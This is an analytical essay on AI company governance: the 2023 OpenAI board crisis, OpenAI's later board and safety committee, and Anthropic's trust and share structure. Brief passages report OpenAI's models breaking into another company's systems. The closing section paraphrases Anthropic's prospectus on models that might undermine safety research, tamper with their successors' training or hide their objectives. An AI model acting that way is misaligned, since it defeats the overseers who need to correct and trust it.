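Hayden Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (The Verge, 2026) that on 16 November 2023 D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day. He testified that he was completely shocked and warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. They published the post anyway, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave the public no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and as a director, and he resigned from the company.

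Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", but they did. Over the weekend, the directors began to negotiate Altman's return while also looking for a permanent replacement. In a call with Anthropic's leaders, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

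Murati turned against Altman's dismissal almost at once. In texts with Altman that Sunday and Monday, she indicated that she had rehired him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman and Brockman in a new subsidiary. On Monday 20 November, more than 700 employees signed a letter to the directors, threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. OpenAI had about 770 employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever also signed.

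Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board with a new one vetted with Nadella's approval.

### Why four votes weren't enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They reversed it because they could not run OpenAI without its employees, who could take jobs elsewhere.

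In a text that weekend, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested stake. The $25 billion averages more than $30 million for each of 770 people, though the shares were certainly not divided equally. If OpenAI collapsed, most of that could vanish, so even an employee who didn't care who ran the company had a strong reason to want Altman back. Many surely also admired him, or were angry at being told so little. In the letter, they objected that "the process" had jeopardised their work.

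Microsoft could make its offer because it needed little from the nonprofit. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's technology except AGI. Microsoft also already supplied the computing power. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had nearly everything it needed to continue OpenAI's work, and the directors would have controlled a charity that owned part of a company with no staff. The nonprofit's financial claim was also small, at 2% of the profits until outside investors had collected up to $261 billion.

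The directors also depended on Murati, whose concerns had done much to persuade them to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". Murati said she had complained about Altman's management because she wanted him to lead better, and had never asked for his removal. She also said that she did not trust the board's process and thought the company was about to fall apart. Isaac (2024) reported only the following March that she had taken her concerns to the board. If the employees had known in November that their interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence, some might have hesitated to sign a letter with her name at the top.

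Better preparation might have changed the outcome. The directors could have lined up Murati's public support or an investor willing to replace Microsoft, and told the staff about the start-up fund. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But preparing would have meant telling more people, and the directors feared that Altman would stop them if he found out. A board with its own investigators and regular contact with senior staff would not have had to choose between preparation and secrecy, because it could have looked into his conduct routinely.

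### Honesty or safety?

The board at first cited only Altman's lack of candour. Shear, who had himself called AI a possible danger to humanity, wrote when he became interim chief executive that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, though many people assumed that fear of AI was the real reason. In her 2026 testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause.

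McCauley's deposition gives the most detailed list. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part.

| Altman's alleged conduct | Concerned safety | Concerned candour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | Yes | No |
| Assured directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Yes | Yes |
| Did not disclose the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India | Yes | Yes |
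| Did not tell the board before launching ChatGPT | Partly | Yes |
| Misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner | No | Yes |
| Said that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six incidents concern candour and at least four concern safety, so counting them does little to distinguish between the two readings. In the three that clearly concern both, the complaint is that Altman gave a false or incomplete account of a safety review. None of the six involves an allegation that a particular model was dangerous.

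Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review mentioned earlier, and WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than safety concerns. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm also ruled out the company's finances as a reason and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They added that accountability matters even more for a company building something as powerful as AGI.

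The review and the reply can be reconciled, because two directors can think that no product so far is unsafe and still refuse to let someone they don't trust develop the next one. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Murati likewise texted Altman during the crisis that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing other people's views in the middle of a quarrel, but her text is the most direct contemporary evidence that the directors were thinking about existential risk.

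The review is weaker evidence than its length and formality might suggest. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director and Taylor himself may have mentioned their long acquaintance as a possible conflict. Zilis complained that the firm never told the public what had really happened. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

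Altman has consistently denied being dishonest. He told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings. When a lawyer reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied or misled them, he said he disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. Four witnesses are more persuasive than one, but these four are not fully independent, because much of what Sutskever believed had come from Murati.

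The directors most likely dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, and Toner and McCauley probably found this intolerable because of the danger of AI. The evidence suggests that Sutskever was concerned mainly with Altman's management. His memo is largely about how Altman treated his executives, and Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

### Would an unworried board have done the same?

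A board can dismiss a chief executive for misleading it even at a company whose products pose no existential risk. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that no nonprofit board should accept the conduct alleged against Altman, even if the model he supposedly released without review turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed that the allegations were true. He also pointed out that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, so its directors would have had to take false statements about safety reviews seriously whatever they personally thought about extinction.

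However, OpenAI was growing extraordinarily fast, and directors who cared mainly about its commercial success would have had much more to lose by removing Altman. They might have reprimanded him, hired a deputy or asked lawyers to investigate first. They probably also would not have spent months trying to add a safety researcher to the board, so one of McCauley's six grievances would not have arisen.

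The narrow margin makes it more likely that the directors' concern about AI mattered. With all six directors present, the dismissal needed all four votes it received. Suppose that each of the four would have had an 80% chance of voting the same way if they had not been worried about AI. If their votes were independent, the chance of all four doing so would have been only 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The directors persuaded one another, which raises that probability towards 80%. Still, an observer could think that, without this concern, each director would probably have voted to dismiss Altman but the vote would probably have failed.

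Taylor and Summers later reviewed the same conduct with far more documents and interviews, and kept Altman. They were less associated with worries about existential risk than Toner and McCauley, so this rough comparison fits the idea that concern made a difference. But they had also just seen the damage that dismissing him would do. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in November and then sat on the board that kept him, and there is no sign that he had become less concerned about AI in between.

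The directors' concern shows more clearly in how they behaved once OpenAI seemed likely to collapse. Executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors also considered handing OpenAI over to a competitor. Directors who thought of it as an ordinary business would hardly have said that or considered such a transfer. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. He withdrew his support for the dismissal to save the company. He held about $4 billion of its shares, though he testified that he was not worried about losing them.

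Sutskever and Toner had both voted to dismiss Altman, and both took the dangers of AI seriously. They disagreed about whether humanity would be worse off without OpenAI, which depends on who would have built the technology instead. Microsoft would probably have built it, with OpenAI's staff and Altman leading them, so destroying OpenAI might not have slowed AI development.

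## OpenAI after those directors left, December 2023 to July 2026

If Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever had been making OpenAI more careful, the company should have become less careful after they left its board in November 2023. This test is weaker than it seems, because there is no public evidence that they ever delayed a model, so their departure may have removed little restraint. Adam D'Angelo, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, also stayed on the board. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to roughly 4,500 by July 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026), and that growth might have changed the company under any board.

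### Who joined the board

When Altman returned as chief executive, the directors were D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and these three decided who came next.

| Director | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 (left in November 2025) | Former US Treasury secretary |
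| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 (later left to become an OpenAI executive) | Head of the grocery delivery company Instacart |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
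| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Head of an infrastructure investment fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Head of the bank BNY |

After the March 2024 appointments, The Information wrote that the board no longer had links to movements like effective altruism and had gained people experienced in governing large companies. Nothing in these directors' careers would have led an outsider to predict unusual caution about extinction. They may still worry about catastrophes, and a former intelligence chief has presumably thought about them more than most people.

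Kolter most resembles the directors who left, because he researches the safety of AI models. He told the Associated Press that his work for the board covered the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI, not only existential concerns (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI announced the two bankers' appointments on 21 July 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, so he knows how a large institution supervises risk, though that risk was financial. Both men's banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, counted six of the ten directors that summer as having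 commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose ties Altman had described in 2023 as too great a conflict.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI published its first safety framework on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. It let the board hold back a model that the company's leaders considered safe, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI had formed the team responsible for the framework in October, while Toner and McCauley were still directors, so the framework may not have been the new board's response to the crisis.

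In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee to recommend safety decisions for all of OpenAI's projects. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Taylor as chair and Altman, who as chief executive was therefore helping to supervise his own decisions. Five senior employees also joined the committee.

Altman left the committee that September. Kolter became its chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its members would also meet regularly with the safety and security teams, which would give them some information that had not passed through Altman.

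For a long time the public could not tell whether the committee had used its power. Kolter declined to say in November 2025, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field. In Not For Private Gain's copy of the testimony, he also says that requests for more data had caused other delays and that the company had not resisted.

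This result goes against the idea that only directors worried about extinction restrain a company, since the earlier board has no known delays and its successor has at least two. But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted or what prompted them, so a two-day wait for a missing test result would count the same as two months spent fixing a dangerous model.

The later board also had more chances to intervene, because OpenAI released models much more often. Suppose the committee reviewed 20 important releases before Kolter testified and delayed two, or 10%. If the earlier board had been equally willing to intervene and had overseen five such releases, there would still be a 59% chance that it delayed none of them (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These counts are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the difference between the boards' records could easily be chance. The committee's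 routine may matter more than anyone's beliefs, because directors who receive test results before every launch can object before the model is released, whereas Toner learned of ChatGPT after its launch.

### What the attorneys general saved

The board's largest decision in this period was about its own power. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the company and been left to do charitable work. Not For Private Gain points out that the proposed charity had no explicit connection to AI safety.

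Directors who feared losing control of AI would probably have been harder to persuade. Toner had been willing to see OpenAI destroyed if the mission required it. But money is also a sufficient explanation, because the new board faced an offer unlike any the previous board had. McKay reports in *Musk v. OpenAI Legal Battle Pushed to 2026* that $20 billion of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting by the end of 2025.

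The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected. OpenAI changed the plan after their "engagement and prompting", in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the final recapitalisation, in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received a stake of about 26% in the for-profit OpenAI Group, and the stake was worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them, although the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not describe that power as exclusive.

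The two states also obtained conditions about safety and independence:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
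- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, in the judgment of the company's board.

The first condition is meant to keep directors' financial motives from affecting their decisions, but their beliefs about AI matter as much as before. Two directors could ignore profit completely and still vote differently on the same evidence. One might approve a fast release because he thinks extinction is far-fetched and expects the model to cure diseases, while the other might vote to wait because he thinks loss of control is likely. If the condition works, concern about existential risk should predict directors' votes better than before.

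Until Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, Kolter was its only member who was not also a director of the company, so the other members were supervising themselves. They could also give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, and with them its control of the company, though they would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.

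The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter's testimony seven months later provided some evidence that it had. But at the same trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. In Adams and Ferreira's terms, the directors had gained the power to block a launch but still depended on the company for nearly all their information about it.

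### The promise of computing power

The closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the change that best fits a story of declining concern. The team studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

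Former insiders told Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that capacity had tripled in a year, the promised share would have been less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI was unwilling to make even this fairly modest sacrifice for its best-known alignment project.

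The change of directors may not have caused this. The concerned directors were on the board for the first four months after the promise and don't seem to have enforced it. Sutskever was both a director and the team's most influential leader, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the dismissal. Even if Toner and McCauley had stayed, the team might have lost its computing power because he was no longer there to argue for it.

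OpenAI continued alignment research after the closure. Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety, including an alignment team, and that other groups had taken over some of the Superalignment team's research. Those 200 people would be about 4% of the employees Palazzolo counted two months later. But most of their work probably concerned current products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Both figures could be right, and the smaller group is more relevant to existential risk.

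### Who left and who came

In October 2024, OpenAI closed a second team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Two of the five employees on the original Safety and Security Committee left that year, one of them for Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI announced the departure of another top safety and policy executive (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

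The board's defeat may have changed the company partly by prompting these departures. Worried employees had seen that directors who shared their concern could not win, and some must have concluded that staying was pointless. Their departures left fewer people to bring problems to the board. But having concerned directors does not reliably keep concerned staff from leaving. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left in 2020 and 2021, while Holden Karnofsky was a director with special responsibility for safety.

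OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, who is responsible for the most severe risks, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to TechCrunch. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, criticised the company's record but conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI.

### Less time for testing

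OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a major new model. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The same week, OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying it was not among the most advanced models.

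Starting the comparison with GPT-4 makes the earlier directors look more cautious than they were, because part of the wait before its release was ordinary product development, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT under the same directors with little formality. By 2025 OpenAI could also improve a model's reasoning without training a new model from the start, so it released models more often, and each differed less from the last. Automated tests had replaced some slower human ones. These changes don't make a week long enough to find unfamiliar dangers, but the earlier directors would have faced the same pressure to test faster if they had stayed.

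OpenAI delayed its first openly downloadable language model since GPT-2. In July 2025, Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reports. OpenAI released the model the following month. It may have been one of the two releases that Kolter's committee formally delayed. As with GPT-2, OpenAI lost little revenue by waiting, because people could use the model without paying.

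### Three versions of the rules

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a second document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI may release a model | Risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a "high" capability | Remaining risk is acceptable |
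| When it must stop development | Risk is "critical" even after safeguards | Capability is "critical" and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent rule |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Included | Moved to other policies | Included, with provisional tiers |
| Size of harm | Many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
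| Clause on rivals' releases | No | Yes | No |

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about whether the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was weaker than the earlier one. The earlier version banned releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI has dropped that ban, but the new rule likewise lets it release a dangerous model if it judges the safeguards good enough. At the "critical" level, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its own standard, which could be very costly. Executives make the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

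The clause on rivals loosens the framework more clearly, because it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

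A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to design a weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. This argument is weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because a second uncontrollable system could do damage that the first had not done. Also, if every company adopted the clause and kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of its least careful competitor, standards across the industry would fall towards that competitor's level.

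Competition explains the clause better than a lack of concerned directors does. Anthropic, whose board was very different from OpenAI's, had added a similar provision to its own framework in October 2024, no more than six months before OpenAI added its clause.

Not For Private Gain calls the 2026 document a watered-down version of the main framework. It is weaker in some ways, since OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts and the document applies mostly to models already released to the public. But it also covers much smaller disasters, covers manipulation again and has a category for loss of control. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of it, whereas the company can rewrite its voluntary framework at will. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the older framework remains in force where the company goes beyond the law. Because OpenAI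 wrote the new document in response to legislation, it is almost no evidence of what OpenAI's directors believe.

OpenAI promised to review the 2025 framework at least once a year but had not updated it by August 2026, when it began rewriting it after that summer's incidents (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Regulation and politics

OpenAI's positions on regulation seem to follow the change of directors closely. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023 but opposed it by 2025. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test for catastrophic risks and held them responsible for some disasters. In 2025 Greg Brockman helped fund a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

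TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act even while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were all directors. In 2024 the company said it opposed California's SB 1047 because such rules should be federal. That was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate, but his later opposition to federal approval was not. Donald Trump's election probably made it easier for Altman to oppose federal approval openly, since the new administration wanted fewer rules, but OpenAI had opposed the California bill three months before the election. The most plausible explanation for all these positions is that OpenAI had more to lose from binding rules as they became more likely to pass.

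By June 2026 political pressure was instead slowing releases. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Earlier that month the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline under an emergency export control order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's directors had reason to expect similar treatment if they refused, so GPT-5.6 would probably have been released in stages whoever sat on the board.

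## Anthropic's concerned founders and its trust, 2021 to October 2026

OpenAI's safety-minded directors were supervising a chief executive they did not trust, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is himself among the most worried people in the industry. He founded the company with six colleagues after leaving OpenAI, and has put the odds of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. If he wants to hold back a dangerous model, he doesn't need a concerned board to push him. The board's beliefs would matter more if commercial pressure changed his mind or someone less worried replaced him.

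Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status doesn't make directors answer to the public or give them a personal reason to care about the public's interests.

### How the trust elects directors

The trust elects directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic value. The share carries no vote on other stockholder business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

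According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board by September 2027. On 14 April 2026, the company announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board and that trust appointees now held a majority.

That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October.

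| Director | Background | Elected by, October 2026 | Elected by, after the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders | Founders |
| Daniela Amodei, chair | President and co-founder | Common stockholders | Founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | Founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Trust |
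| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former Trump White House official | Trust (inferred) | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | Trust | Trust |
| Vacant | Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, until May | Trust | Trust |

Under the charter in force that month, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. With one seat empty, the trust's three directors could all have voted to delay a model and still lost to the other three. Five months later the trustees had not filled the seat, which they would presumably have hurried to do if they were anxious to restrain Amodei.

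Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors. The founders helped choose the original five. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, says this arrangement could either preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. That independence is mainly financial, and even that is limited. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who wants such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

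Trustees cannot stop a model themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), but they can advise executives and replace directors. Anthropic must also notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give them time to act through the board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz, adds that the trust can block some important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

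Those terms matter because stockholders may be able to override the trust. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how large the supermajority had to be, and that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A Harvard law paper covered by Fortune (2026) preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but raised the same problem.

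The company's charter doesn't settle whether the trust can be dissolved without its consent. As loops reads it, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent, so any power to dissolve the trust without that consent must come from the trust agreement. In early October Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that may restrict which directors the trust can appoint.

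### From alignment research to central banking

Three of the first five trustees had worked on AI risk or in the effective altruism movement. They were Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who had founded CSET and studied catastrophic risks; and Zachary Robinson, who later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, ran global health charities.

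By October 2026 only Shah remained, as chair. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other members as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Cuéllar's seat was vacant. Anthropic's prospectus describes a body of trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four members have expertise in most of these areas, but none has made a career in AI safety.

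Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That fairly describes its members, but the change began before the trust elected its first director, Kreps, in May 2024. Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano had left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work for the US government. The remaining trustees, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, elected Kreps and chose Hastings a year later. So even when effective altruists had a strong presence on the trust, it appointed experienced technology executives.

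Luke Muehlhauser, the last outside director known for working on AI risk, left Anthropic's board the same month that Kreps arrived. Muehlhauser, whom the trust had not chosen, stepped down to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had once bought a seat on OpenAI's board. His departure left Anthropic's board with no AI safety researchers in October 2026, when OpenAI's nonprofit board had two.

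There is still a good case for broad expertise. Trustees pick directors rather than judge whether a model is safe, and people who have run central banks or large research projects probably know more about picking directors than alignment researchers do. A former head of the Federal Reserve may also find it easier to resist angry investors in a company worth over a trillion dollars. Governments, charities and rival companies often seek out specialists in AI safety, which is partly why the trust lost two of them so quickly.

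The weakness in this case is that somebody has to decide how much danger justifies giving up billions in revenue, and experience running institutions does not settle that. Bernanke and Christiano might agree about what makes a competent director and disagree about whether to appoint one who would halt a training run on ambiguous evidence. Stubbs said on his appointment that he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term, but an outsider can infer little from that about how he would decide. For now the trust mostly adds competence and public credibility. It may also add restraint, but nobody can tell because its directors have never publicly opposed Amodei.

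### What the founders keep

The sale of shares to the public gives Anthropic's founders more formal power over other stockholders. A company owned by the seven founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute this voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

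Amodei needs three other founders to form a majority, so he does not control Anthropic alone. The founders also don't need to own much of the company. Each has about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the total, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, each stake would be worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the donations. The pledge reduces the founders' financial incentive to race ahead but does not remove it.

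The founders cannot vote on the trust's four seats, but the trust has less control over one of those seats than over the other three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch, reports that when the trust nominates one "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters article.

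A majority of the seven-seat board is four, so the designated seat could decide a dispute between the trust and management. If the trustees wanted a fourth director who would vote to stop a launch, the committee could ask the staff to reject that person. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive in November 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its position on safety, and they might side with the trust if the founders became careless. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

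The trust becomes more important when the founders leave, which may take a long time. If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are still there is 99.9% after three years and about 49% after 20. Anyone who expects the most dangerous decisions within a few years should therefore pay more attention to what the founders believe than to who the trustees are. The trust is better protection against a slower failure, in which the leaders of a successful company gradually forget why it was founded.

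It is unclear how Anthropic's executives and board divide power over releases. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he is used to waiting years for safety tests before selling a product. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a documented power to halt releases, but Anthropic has not publicly given its committee that power.

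### Existential risk in a prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Many of these words are about competition, regulation and other things that every company warns about. But Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern.

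The more specific warnings are about loss of control. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage about autonomous systems that might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that research or tamper with the training of its successors. The company adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

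In Mowshowitz's critical reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Executives who expected to sacrifice a large part of the company's profits would have had good legal reasons to tell investors. The mild language is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's executives expected no such sacrifice, although a company's lawyers will prefer an open-ended warning to a specific plan.
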